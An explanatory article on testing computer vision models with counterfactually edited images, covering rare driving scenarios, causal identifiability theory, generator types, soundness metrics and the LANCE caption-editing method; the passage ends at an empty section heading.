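# Counterfactual synthetic images for testing computer vision on rare cases

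## Why rare cases are tested with altered images

A counterfactual test image is a version of a real photograph or scan in which someone has changed one feature and tried to leave the rest as it was. Researchers show the original, called the source image, and the altered version to the same vision model and compare its answers. Because the model stays fixed, any difference in its answers must come from a difference between the images. The method is mainly useful for situations too rare or too dangerous to photograph in large numbers.

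A driving model receives a front-camera photograph of a clear two-lane road and correctly returns "keep speed, keep lane". An image editor then adds a fallen tree across the lane, about twenty metres ahead. The rest of the scene is unchanged, but the right answer is now to slow down. A model that still returns "keep speed" has failed on a case its developers may never have caught on camera. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) inserts 50 different objects into road scenes in this way, including a fallen tree. The test can also remove an object. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) starts with a scene in which a tree blocks the car's lane and the car changes lanes. Once the tree is removed, the car should drive straight on. If it still changes lanes, the tree was not the reason for the lane change.

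Some models change their output as they should when an image is altered. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians. In the examples it shows, the driving model planned a shorter path or added braking.

### What an ordinary test set leaves out

Developers usually test a vision model on a held-out test set, which is a set of images collected along with the training images but not used for training. The score is an average over the test set. If f(x) is the model's output for image x and y is the correct label, accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for pairs (x, y) drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Accuracy is a good guide to how the model will do on new images from that distribution.

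Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) developed *LANCE*, a method for stress-testing models with edited photographs. They object to judging models by average accuracy on a test set, because it treats every image alike and does not distinguish between types of error. Test sets also contain few rare concepts, and even fewer rare combinations of concepts. In their example, a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labels a photograph of a dog sled but is highly sensitive to the breed of the dog.

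Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data the model receives in use. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in weather, image quality and operating environment as typical causes, and notes that even large pretrained models lose accuracy under them. For example, when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, all its new images differ from the old ones, even if none looks unusual on its own.

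The long tail consists of the many situations that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what a system meets. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that the term had no clear definition, and working definitions since then have varied widely. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks kinds of scene by their frequency in an older driving dataset and draws the line at 80% of the total. Since 88% of the scenes are in daytime, all night driving falls in the tail. Waymo, the robotaxi company, used a much stricter standard. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a search through 6,391,012 miles of its driving logs, in which automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected some 70% of what remained, which left about 0.03%. Night driving is roughly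 400 times as common as that, so a claim that a model "handles the long tail" means little without a definition of the tail.

### The arithmetic of rarity

If a condition appears in 1 of every 100,000 frames, a tester who wants 300 examples of it needs 30 million frames on average. One camera recording ten frames a second, the rate in Waymo's dataset, would take about 833 hours to record them.

A well-funded company can record 833 hours of driving, but the resulting 300 frames may show only three fallen trees, because a tree that stays in view for ten seconds fills 100 frames. To get 300 different trees at the same frame rate, the tester needs 3 billion frames, or about 83,000 hours. Combinations of conditions are rarer still. If 12% of driving happens at night and trees are equally likely to fall at any hour, a fallen tree at night appears in about 1 of 830,000 frames. Getting 300 such frames,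 not necessarily of different trees, requires recording 250 million.

The worst events are too rare for any test fleet to cover. Liu and Feng estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles on average per fatal crash. They also show why more ordinary data does little to help a model learn. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the data, the dangerous moments, carries information on how to improve the model. If the size of the individual signals does not depend on whether the moment is dangerous, an estimate that averages over all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that counts only the dangerous moments. When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large.

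Editing an image takes about the same time and money however rare the condition is. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 5,079 attempted edits, each to one object or attribute of a picture, of which 4,396 succeeded. The work took about 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan. At that rate, producing 300 images of fallen trees would take a little over an hour and cost less than 50 yuan, not including checking. The edited images show how a model behaves when a fallen tree is present, but not how often fallen trees occur.

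### Four things that resemble a counterfactual test image

Several other techniques test models with altered or generated images, and papers sometimes use their names interchangeably. The techniques differ in what they change and in how the change affects the correct answer.

| Kind of picture | What changes | What the correct answer becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test image | One meaningful feature of a real image, chosen by the tester | Known in advance; usually the same as before |
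| Pixel-level adversarial example | Pixel values, by amounts too small to notice, computed to fool a model | The same as before |
| Simple corruption | The whole image, by a fixed formula such as blur or brightness | The same as before |
| Wholly synthetic scene | Everything; there is no source image | Whatever the scene's program specifies |
| Counterfactual explanation | As little as possible, until the model's output flips | Left open |

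The tester must know the correct answer for the edited image. This requirement is called label preservation because in most studies the edit doesn't change the answer. For example, a picture of a dog sled still shows a dog sled if the dogs are changed to another breed. In driving, the edit often does change the correct answer, and the tester then checks whether the model fails to change its answer too. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. When the researchers edited clear road scenes to show fog, rain or snow, the models often kept the decision they had given for the clear road.

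Adversarial examples and simple corruptions both change an image without changing its correct label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines the difference between them. Adversarial robustness is the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all distortions δ smaller than some budget b, which is the classifier's accuracy under the worst distortion tailored to it. Corruption robustness is the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over a set of corruptions c that anyone can apply to any image without knowing the model. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption, including blur, sensor noise, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. These corruptions take little compute and are exactly repeatable. But formulas of this kind cannot add a tree to a road, and weather does not produce the tiny distortions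 used in adversarial attacks.

A wholly synthetic scene gives the tester the most control. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports finding no dataset of traffic images that were identical except for one feature, so it uses images made for the study in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulator redraws the rest of the scene from the same description, so only the chosen feature changes. However, neither image is a photograph, so the model may behave differently on both than it would on a real street.

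Counterfactual explanations cause the most confusion, since they share half the name. They answer a question about a decision already made. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the case of a bank customer whom an algorithm has refused a loan: with €5,000 more salary and one outstanding loan fewer, she would have got it. To find such an explanation, one searches for the input x′ that minimises

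d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y*)

where d measures how far x′ has moved from the original x, d′ measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y*, and λ sets the balance between them. The same search produces adversarial examples. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats the two as one formal problem and points out that the choice of d influences which of them comes out. Freiesleben holds that they stay distinct. An adversarial example must be a mistake, an output that disagrees with the true label, and it need only be close enough to the original to serve. An explanation need not involve any mistake, but it has to be the closest input that does the job.

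In both searches, the tester fixes the output and looks for a change to the image that produces it. In a counterfactual test, the tester usually fixes the change and observes the output, and tends to alter different parts of the image. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects smiles. A search for an explanation might alter the lips, which a smile detector should respond to, until the classification changes. Their own test would change the hair colour, which should not affect the output.

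### How generators make the pictures

Three families of generative model are common in this field. The generator is the program that produces or edits the test images, whichever family it belongs to.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a mean and a spread for each number in a short list called the latent code. The decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn at random using those means and spreads. Training penalises differences between the rebuilt image and the original, as well as codes that stray from a standard bell curve. The second penalty packs the codes together without large gaps, so decoding a slightly altered code gives a slightly different but still sensible image. VAEs are quick and fairly stable to train, but their images tend to be blurry.

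In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, while another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images are hard to tell from photographs. GANs produce much sharper images than VAEs, but their training can be unstable. A plain GAN also has no encoder, so editing a real photograph requires first finding the random numbers that would reproduce it, and the match is rarely exact.

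A diffusion model is a network trained on real images with random noise added, from a trace to enough that nothing recognisable is left. It learns to estimate the noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a text description. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, credit diffusion models with better quality, greater stability and simpler training than GANs. Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, work on an autoencoder's latent codes instead of pixels, which takes much less computing.

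Text-guided editing alters an existing picture instead of generating a new one. It was hard at first because changing one word of the description could make a diffusion model return a completely different scene. To avoid this, Prabhu and colleagues run the diffusion process in reverse, from the photograph to the noise that would regenerate it. They then generate again from the changed description while reusing the original's attention maps, which record the parts of the picture each word governs. Inpainting is a cruder but safer method in which the editor marks a region and the model repaints only that region. Zarei and colleagues mark everything except the car, so that any new detection error comes from the surroundings and not from a changed car. By 2026, many researchers were simply sending a photograph and an instruction to a commercial service. *TrafficImag* (2026) compares GPT Image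 2, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, partly by measuring how much the picture changes outside the region the edit was meant to affect.

Researchers often check edits in bulk with CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and texts to vectors in the same space. CLIP learned from a very large number of captioned images to place each image near its own caption and far from the others, so the angle between two vectors roughly measures how well an image and a text match. To judge an edit, Prabhu and colleagues check whether the shift from the old image to the new one points in the same direction as the shift from the old caption to the new one. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary colour photographs, and Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that its vectors may be a poor fit for other kinds of imagery, such as thermal images.

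### Is the label right, is the picture realistic, would the real case agree?

These are the questions to put to any test of this kind, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Labels go wrong when the image editor doesn't do exactly what the tester asked. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows examples in aerial images. The editor left some vehicles in a scene when it should have removed them all, failed to turn sunny weather cloudy, and moved or recoloured vehicles when it should have changed only the weather. If the labels list no vehicles but one remains, a detector that finds it is marked wrong.

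Realism is how closely an image resembles a real photograph of the situation, while plausibility is whether, and how often, the situation could occur. A flawless picture of a tree hovering above the road is realistic but not plausible. When an image is unrealistic, a model may fail because of flaws in the image rather than because the situation is rare. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts pedestrians and cars into the path of driving models, acknowledges that a model might fail to brake because it dismisses the object as an artefact. An ordinary object detector recognised almost all the inserted objects, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a driving model may be sensitive to flaws that don't affect a detector.

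The remaining question is fidelity, or how closely a model's behaviour on a synthetic image matches its behaviour on the real counterpart. This is the hardest question to answer because the images are usually made when real counterparts are scarce. Foutter and colleagues, whose models were not trained on AI-generated images, treat their scores on edited scenes as a sign of direction rather than a measure of driving competence. The *ReactBench-AD* team found some real cases in which models that work from a single frame also failed to brake for stationary vehicles, but the team still had to edit the record of the car's own motion.

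## What causal theory says a counterfactual image can show

Nobody can photograph the same stretch of road at the same moment both with and without a fallen tree. A generator has to produce one of the two images, and the tester has to argue that it resembles what the camera would have recorded. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical theory of claims about what would have happened, and medical imaging researchers have applied it to generated images. Most image editing does not meet the theory's strict conditions for such claims. An edited image can still teach a tester a good deal, but it supports weaker claims.

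### Structural causal models and the three steps

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that describe how the variable gets its value. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, write each equation as

x_k := f_k(ε_k; pa_k)

Here pa_k stands for the parents of x_k, the variables that cause it directly, and ε_k is noise, which represents every other influence. Arrows from parents to children form the causal graph, which must not contain loops. For a medical scan, the image is one of the variables, and its parents might be the scanner, the patient's age and the disease. Most work on images also assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes.

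Such a model can answer questions about a population, such as how bright scans would be if a hospital moved all its patients to a new scanner. The answer averages over every value the noise might take. A counterfactual question concerns one case: how bright would this patient's scan have been on the new scanner? Now the noise has to be the noise of this particular scan. Pearl's method has three steps:

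1. Abduction: infer the noise from the observed case.
2. Action: set the chosen cause to its new value, overriding whatever normally determines it.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on that cause, using the inferred noise.

Suppose the average brightness b of a scan follows b = 50 + 20s + u, where s is 0 for the old scanner and 1 for the new one, and u is noise that reflects the patient's anatomy and position. A scan from the old scanner has a brightness of 56, so u = 6. Setting s to 1 and keeping u at 6 gives the brightness this scan would have had on the new scanner, which is 50 + 20 + 6 = 76.

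### Why data may not settle the answer

That answer depends on the equation, and different equations can fit the same data. The equation above, which we can call the shift model, sets brightness to 50 + u on the old scanner and 70 + u on the new one. A rival flip model also uses 50 + u for the old scanner, but uses 70 − u for the new one. If u is symmetric about zero, 70 + u and 70 − u have the same distribution, so the two models predict the same distribution of brightness on each scanner. For the patient above, however, u is 6, so the shift model gives 76 on the new scanner and the flip model gives 64.

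To decide between the two models, someone would have to scan the same patient on both machines with everything else unchanged. Collecting more scans or randomly assigning patients to scanners would not help, because both models predict the same spread of brightness for each group.

The ambiguity affects only some test results. For a detector that raises an alarm when brightness exceeds 60, both models predict the same share of alarms on the new scanner. But under the shift model, the detector's output changes only for scans with u between −10 and 10, which is 68% of them if u follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Under the flip model, it changes for every scan. A tester can therefore report the overall alarm rate without choosing between the models, but not how many individual outputs changed.

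Under the general definition in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025), a counterfactual query is identifiable if any two causal models with the same observational distribution give the same answer to it. The brightness query fails this test. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that image counterfactuals are not identifiable in general, even given the observational distribution and the correct causal graph. It offers an estimator with a weaker guarantee, that its answers about the features of the edited image stay within the tightest bounds the data and graph allow. Even this guarantee rules out some natural-looking edits. For example, an editor that always leaves grey hair unchanged can produce images that are inconsistent with the graph.

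To get a single answer, one has to assume more. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) sorts earlier work into two approaches, which restrict either the causal graph or the equations. For brightness, it is enough to restrict the equations so that a higher u pushes brightness in the same direction on both scanners. Each scan then keeps its rank. If F_0 and F_1 are the cumulative distributions of brightness on the old and new scanners, the counterfactual is

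b* = F_1⁻¹(F_0(b))

With the same bell curve, a brightness of 56 exceeds about 73% of scans from the old scanner, and 76 exceeds the same share from the new one. The flip model's value of 64 exceeds only 27% of scans from the new scanner.

The noise itself need not be recoverable. In a similar example, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare two models that assign noise values of 0.8 and 0.2 to the same observation. Both give a counterfactual of 1.8 because each preserves ranks. A third model fits the same data but reverses the ranks when the cause changes, and gives 1.2. The researchers compare rank preservation to an assumption in epidemiology that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. Whether rank preservation is reasonable depends on the case. For two X-ray machines, it seems plausible for overall brightness, but less so for every detail that their software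 sharpens or suppresses.

### From one number to a whole image

The argument from ranks does not carry over directly to images, because an image has thousands of pixels and no natural ranking. Requiring each image to correspond to exactly one noise value does not make the counterfactual unique. For example, if the noise is a round cloud of points in two dimensions, rotating it by any angle leaves it looking the same, so a model can rotate the noise whenever the scanner changes and still fit all the data. The flip model does the same thing in one dimension, and in higher dimensions there are infinitely many such models. Ruling out hidden common causes does not remove the ambiguity either. For this point, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues cite *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman, 2023), among others.

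Their own solution comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For each setting of the parents, they choose the map T from noise to images that minimises the average squared distance travelled. By a theorem of Yann Brenier, this map is unique and satisfies

⟨T(u₁) − T(u₂), u₁ − u₂⟩ ≥ 0

for any two noise values u₁ and u₂. This extends the idea of an increasing function to many dimensions. It excludes the troublesome rotations, and the paper proves that the resulting counterfactuals preserve a multidimensional form of rank.

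In practice, a neural network learns a velocity field v that carries noise gradually to images. Abduction runs the flow backwards from the observed image x under its original parents, and prediction runs it forwards under the new parents pa*:

u = x − ∫ v_t(x_t; pa) dt, then x* = u + ∫ v_t(x_t; pa*) dt

The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the noise has as many dimensions as the image, and that the distributions are smooth and fill bounded convex regions. The authors call the absence of hidden common causes a strong assumption in most real settings. The method also assumes that the true equation is of the kind that minimizes the average squared distance between original and changed values. In the brightness example, moving every old scan up by 20 gives a squared distance of 400, while flipping gives an average of 800, so the method would choose the shift and answer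 76. If the new scanner actually reversed the order of patients, that answer would be wrong, and ordinary data would not reveal the error.

Hidden common causes are likely in medicine. A hospital with sicker patients may also own newer scanners, so scanner and anatomy are related in the data even though neither causes the other. If the data record the hospital, they may satisfy Pearl's backdoor criterion. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) had already shown that in this case a one-to-one correspondence between noise and images is sufficient if the noise distribution varies enough from hospital to hospital. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar result for causes that act on the image only through a recorded intermediate variable.

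They tested the theory on a problem with known answers. Each data point lies on its own ellipse-like curve. Two hidden noise variables set the curve's dimensions, and an observed angle sets the point's position on it. Given one point, the model has to predict where it would have been at every other angle. When the angle was random, the average error was 607% for the earlier paper's method and 0.76% for the optimal transport flow. A flow without optimal transport had an error of 2.30% with 50 computing steps but 33.6% with two, compared with 1.06% for the optimal transport version with two. However, these points have only two coordinates each, while a small X-ray image of 192 by 192 pixels has 36,864, and the researchers say that scaling optimal transport to large problems remains a challenge.

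### Generators built from causal equations

Pawlowski and colleagues had introduced the deep structural causal model five years earlier. It keeps the causal graph but replaces each equation with a neural network. For single numbers such as age or brain volume, they used normalising flows, which are networks that can be inverted exactly, so abduction only requires running them backwards. For the image, they used a VAE that also receives the values of the image's parents in the graph.

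The VAE's blurriness need not spoil the result. From the latent code z of the image x, the decoder draws an average image μ twice, once with the old parents and once with the new ones, and the method adds the difference to the original:

x* = x + [μ(z; pa*) − μ(z; pa)]

Any fine detail that the decoder cannot draw comes straight from the original image.

The first test used handwritten digits that the authors had altered so that thicker strokes were also brighter. They knew the true equations and could compute the true counterfactuals. By those equations, a digit of average thickness, 2.5, has a brightness of about 160 if its brightness noise is zero. Thickening it by 2 should raise the brightness to about 252. Pawlowski and colleagues asked three models to thicken digits by 2 and measured the average pixel error:

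- A model in which the image did not depend on thickness or brightness left it unchanged, with an error of 41.6.
- A model in which both affected the image, but thickness did not affect brightness, drew thicker digits of the same brightness, with an error of 31.8.
- The model with the full graph changed both, with an error of 17.6.

The same authors then modelled brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, with age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the fluid-filled ventricles as variables. Raising a person's age in the model shrank the brain and slightly enlarged the ventricles, while the folds of the cortex stayed recognisable. The authors had no true counterfactual to compare these images with, but suggest a second scan of the same person some years later as an approximate check. They say that any conclusion depends on the assumed causal graph being correct.

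*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaced the image network with a hierarchical VAE, which has a stack of latent codes instead of one. In tests that asked for a different digit, a classifier recognised the requested digit in 99.5% of cases, compared with 83.2% for the 2020 design and 97.9% for a retuned version of that design. The new design also produced sharp brain scans and chest X-rays at 192 by 192 pixels.

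The 2023 paper also describes a failure that could mislead a tester. If the latent codes contain enough information to rebuild the image, the decoder can ignore the new parent values and nearly reproduce the original. A model under test will then give the same answer and appear robust, even though the image has hardly changed. The paper addresses this by training separate networks to predict each attribute from an image, then fine-tuning the generator until those networks detect the requested values in its output. On brain scans with an edited sex, this raised the sex classifier's score from about 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. However, the paper uses the same networks to guide the fine-tuning and to grade the result, so some of the gain may reflect the generator fitting those networks rather than making better edits.

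All these generators require the values of each image's causal parents, but medical records are often incomplete. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses generated images to measure robustness to irrelevant variables. It relies on a version of these generators that also predicts missing attributes from the image.

### Checking a generator without the true answer

True counterfactuals are almost never available, so *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing image generators for properties that follow from Pearl's axioms. It treats the generator as a function f(x, pa, pa*) of the image, the current values of its causal parents, and their new values.

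- Composition: f(x, pa, pa) = x. If no parent changes, the image should come back unchanged. The score is the distance between the two images, after one pass or several. The output is a control image, an image passed through the generator without the edit, and testers can use it to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of synthesis.
- Effectiveness: the new image should show the requested values pa*. Since no perfect judge exists, a trained classifier usually reads them.
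- Reversibility: f(f(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa) = x. Making the edit and then undoing it should restore the original. This holds only if the true equation is invertible, which is hard to establish for real images.

A generator that fails these tests is flawed, but one that passes may still be wrong. The shift and flip models of brightness both pass. Each returns 56 when the scanner stays the same, produces a typical brightness for the new scanner when it changes, and returns to 56 when it changes back. Yet for the new scanner, one gives 76 and the other 64. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) warn that good scores on these tests are not evidence of causal validity.

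A useless generator can also score well on individual measures. Monteiro and colleagues tested one that simply returned its input. On coloured digits, it scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but when asked for a new digit it succeeded only 10.5% of the time. A VAE that ignored the input image and drew a fresh digit produced the right one 97.1% of the time but had a composition error of 19.0. An ordinary VAE produced the right digit 98.7% of the time with a composition error of 6.0. After ten passes without any edit, its error had grown to 17.4, almost as high as that of the VAE that ignored its input. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three scores cannot rank two generators unless one is clearly better on all of them.

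The trade-off also appears within a single generator. Monteiro and colleagues used a model with 42 layers of latent variables on photographs of faces. When they inferred all 42 from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the classifier's score for the requested smile was 0.85. Inferring only eight raised the smile score to 0.93 but increased the composition error to 20.9.

Correlations in the training data can also make a generator change features that should stay fixed. In one version of the coloured digits, each digit had its own narrow range of colours. A VAE trained on them tended to change the colour when only the digit was supposed to change, and its colour error rose from 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points. Rebalancing the data reduced the error only to 6.4, because some combinations of digit and colour never occurred. When 1% of the digits had random colours, rebalancing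 reduced it to 2.3. By analogy, if every hospital in a dataset has only one type of scanner, a generator may change features of the patients along with the scanner. A few exceptions in the data could help a lot.

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) compared three types of generator on altered digits, celebrity faces and brain scans. They left out reversibility because some edits cannot be undone, and added measures of realism and of how much else each edit changed. In the results selected here, distortion is a perceptual distance between the original and its control image. The realism score, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

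| Measure | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: distortion without an edit (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Digits: requested digit recognised | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
| Faces, two attributes: distortion without an edit | 0.295 | 0.063 | 0.290 |
| Faces, two attributes: FID (lower is better) | 66.4 | 22.0 | 31.6 |
| Faces, four attributes: FID | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
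| Faces, four attributes: F1 for requested baldness | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Brain scans: distortion without an edit | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
| Brain scans: error in requested ventricle volume | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Brain scans: FID | 278.2 | 74.7 | 113.7 |

The hierarchical VAE performed best in most comparisons. The GAN produced the most realistic faces when the graph had four attributes, but it altered people's features and backgrounds. The most relevant result for testing rare cases is the one for baldness, where even the best generator scored only 0.61. Melistas and colleagues attribute the poor results to the scarcity of baldness in the training photographs. Either the generator or the classifier used to score it may be at fault. In both cases, the rare attributes that testers most need synthetic images of are the hardest to produce and check.

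The benchmark's face images were all 64 by 64 pixels, and the hierarchical VAE failed when the authors tried 256 by 256. They did not test diffusion models, which lacked a straightforward way to infer the noise. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) has since defined the three soundness measures for a diffusion-based method. The optimal transport flows of 2025 also improved on the hierarchical VAE for chest X-rays. After edits to recorded race, a classifier's performance at predicting race differed from its performance on real images by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.64 for the hierarchical VAE. For edits to disease, a plain flow did better than the optimal transport version. The authors suspect that either the approximation of optimal transport was poor or there were hidden common causes, which would violate the assumptions of their theorem.

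### Editing from a text prompt

Most testers of driving and general-purpose vision models edit images with text instructions and use no causal graph. Some of their methods still resemble the three steps. For example, the method of Prabhu and colleagues recovers the noise behind a photograph before regenerating it. But these methods don't specify which variables exist or which depend on which.

Without a causal graph, an image editor has no rule for which other features should change along with the edited one. Melistas and colleagues show edits of this kind in which changing a man into a woman leaves the beard, and making a bald man younger leaves him bald. A text-guided editor may also change too much. It has learned from captioned pictures, in which snow tends to appear with bare trees and empty pavements, so a request for snow may also remove leaves and pedestrians. If a driving model then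 changes its decision, the tester cannot tell whether the snow was responsible.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) proposes separate names for the two kinds of picture. An image counterfactual is any altered image that keeps the identity of the original, while a causal counterfactual also follows a causal model. The paper leaves open when the causal kind is worth the extra effort.

Running the same model on the original and edited images shows how it responds to that particular change, and this requires no causal graph of the world. For many diagnostic tests, that may be enough. The tester may not want the change's knock-on effects in the image. A real tree across the road would make other cars brake, and their brake lights might be enough to make a driving model slow down. To find out whether the model responds to the tree itself, the tester should leave the other cars as they were. Monteiro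 and colleagues include such edits in the theory as "partial" counterfactuals, which change one parent of the image and hold all the others at their old values.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, take a similar view even though they use a deep structural causal model. They call their images "controlled synthetic stress-test samples" and judge them by whether they predict changes in accuracy on real scans. The images predicted these changes better than simple adjustments to contrast or brightness did. In their causal graph, the scanner affects the image, as does recorded sex in the chest X-ray data, and neither affects the other. Changing the scanner therefore changes only the image, so the method's main advantage over a plain editor is probably that it learned the scanners' appearance from real scans and reuses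 each patient's latent code.

The reply covers the claim that a model changes its answer when one feature of an image changes, but not the claim that the model would have failed on this patient if she had gone to the other scanner. That claim requires the assumptions about noise and ranks. A graph can also help show whether an edit changes the correct answer. In the chest X-ray graph of the 2023 paper, age is a cause of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Changing the scanner does not change the diagnosis, but making a healthy patient thirty years older might. A tester who edits age and keeps the old label has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that age does not affect the disease.

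## Experiments that change one feature of a photograph

In 2023, three research groups published methods for testing image classifiers by changing one feature of the test images at a time. All three used diffusion models and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. LANCE, by Prabhu and colleagues, changes a photograph by editing its caption. A second group generated new pictures that resembled those in ImageNet, and a third cut objects out of photographs and put them back at a different size or in a different place. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers and generators are old, but newer studies use similar designs and have similar problems.

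### Editing a photograph through its caption

LANCE begins with a captioning model, which describes the photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one element of the caption. For example, it may change "a hockey puck on a wooden table" to "a hockey puck on a marble table". It can change the sentence's subject, its object, an adjective, the background (including the weather), or the type of picture (for example, from a photo to a painting). The language model is LLaMA-7B, a small open model that Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 600 example edits from GPT-3.5.

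The edit should not change the image's correct label, so a filter discards a caption if the edit is too close in meaning to the label. The researchers checked 500 edited captions by hand and found that 89% contained the type of change they had asked for. The filter caught 98.4% of the edits that would have changed the correct label. One edit it missed turned a typewriter into a painting in an image labelled "space bar", so the label probably no longer applied.

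To turn the edited caption into an edited photograph, LANCE first recovers the noise behind the original. Simply running the denoising steps in reverse is not accurate enough, because each step adds a small error and a technique called guidance magnifies it. At step t, the network estimates the noise in the current latent code z_t twice, once with the embedding C of the caption and once with the embedding ∅ of an empty text. It then combines the two estimates:

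ε̃ = w · ε(z_t, t, C) + (1 − w) · ε(z_t, t, ∅)

The guidance scale w determines how strongly the caption steers the image. LANCE uses Stable Diffusion, which has a default scale of 7.5. At that scale, the noise estimates with and without the caption have weights of 7.5 and −6.5, so small errors in them can grow large.

Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, found a way around this. They first run the process in reverse with w = 1, which gives the empty text no weight, and record the latent codes z*_0 to z*_T along the way. Then they run it forwards from the noise z*_T with w = 7.5. At each step they adjust the embedding of the empty text to keep the new path close to the recorded one:

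min over ∅_t of ‖ z*_{t−1} − z_{t−1}(z̄_t, ∅_t, C) ‖²

Here ∅_t is the empty-text embedding for step t, z̄_t is the code reached by the forward run, and z_{t−1}(z̄_t, ∅_t, C) is the code after one more denoising step. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences. The caption's embedding and the network's weights don't change, so the caption can still be edited afterwards. A later method, *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), produces visually equivalent reconstructions more than 30 times faster.

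### Keeping the layout while changing the words

Having the right noise is not enough. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, generated a lemon cake and then used the same noise to ask for other kinds of cake. The new pictures had completely different layouts, so the method also needs the original caption's attention maps. Each map is a table of weights

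M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

in which M_ij is the influence of word j on position i of the picture. The network computes the rows of Q from the picture and the rows of K from the words, and d is the length of each row. The softmax function makes the weights at each position add up to 1. Hertz and colleagues run the diffusion process for both captions side by side and substitute the original maps into the edited run. If the new caption has extra words, those keep their own maps.

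The rest of the picture changes if maps are substituted in too few steps, but the edit may fail if they are substituted in too many. When the researchers changed "bicycle" to "car" and kept the original maps throughout, the result was still a bicycle. Substituting maps only in the early steps, which determine most of the composition, is a compromise. LANCE does this for the first 80% of steps. For a second kind of map, which relates parts of the picture to one another, it tries six settings between 40% and 90%, because larger edits such as a new background need substitution in fewer steps.

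*Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that the results of null-text inversion were highly sensitive to wording, both in the caption used for an image and in the choice of synonym for the edited word.

To choose among the settings and discard failed edits, LANCE relies on its CLIP check, with the encoders E_I for images and E_T for texts:

φ = [(E_I(x′) − E_I(x)) · (E_T(c′) − E_T(c))] / (‖E_I(x′) − E_I(x)‖ · ‖E_T(c′) − E_T(c)‖)

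In this formula, x and c are the original image and caption, and x′ and c′ are the edited ones. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the change in the image and the change in the caption, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Prabhu and colleagues keep images that score above 0.2. This corresponds to an angle of less than about 78 degrees, so an image can pass even if the editor also changed other things. They print the criterion as one minus this cosine, but that would reject the best edits, so they presumably used the cosine itself. They also require the new image to match the new caption better than the old one.

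### What happened to the classifiers

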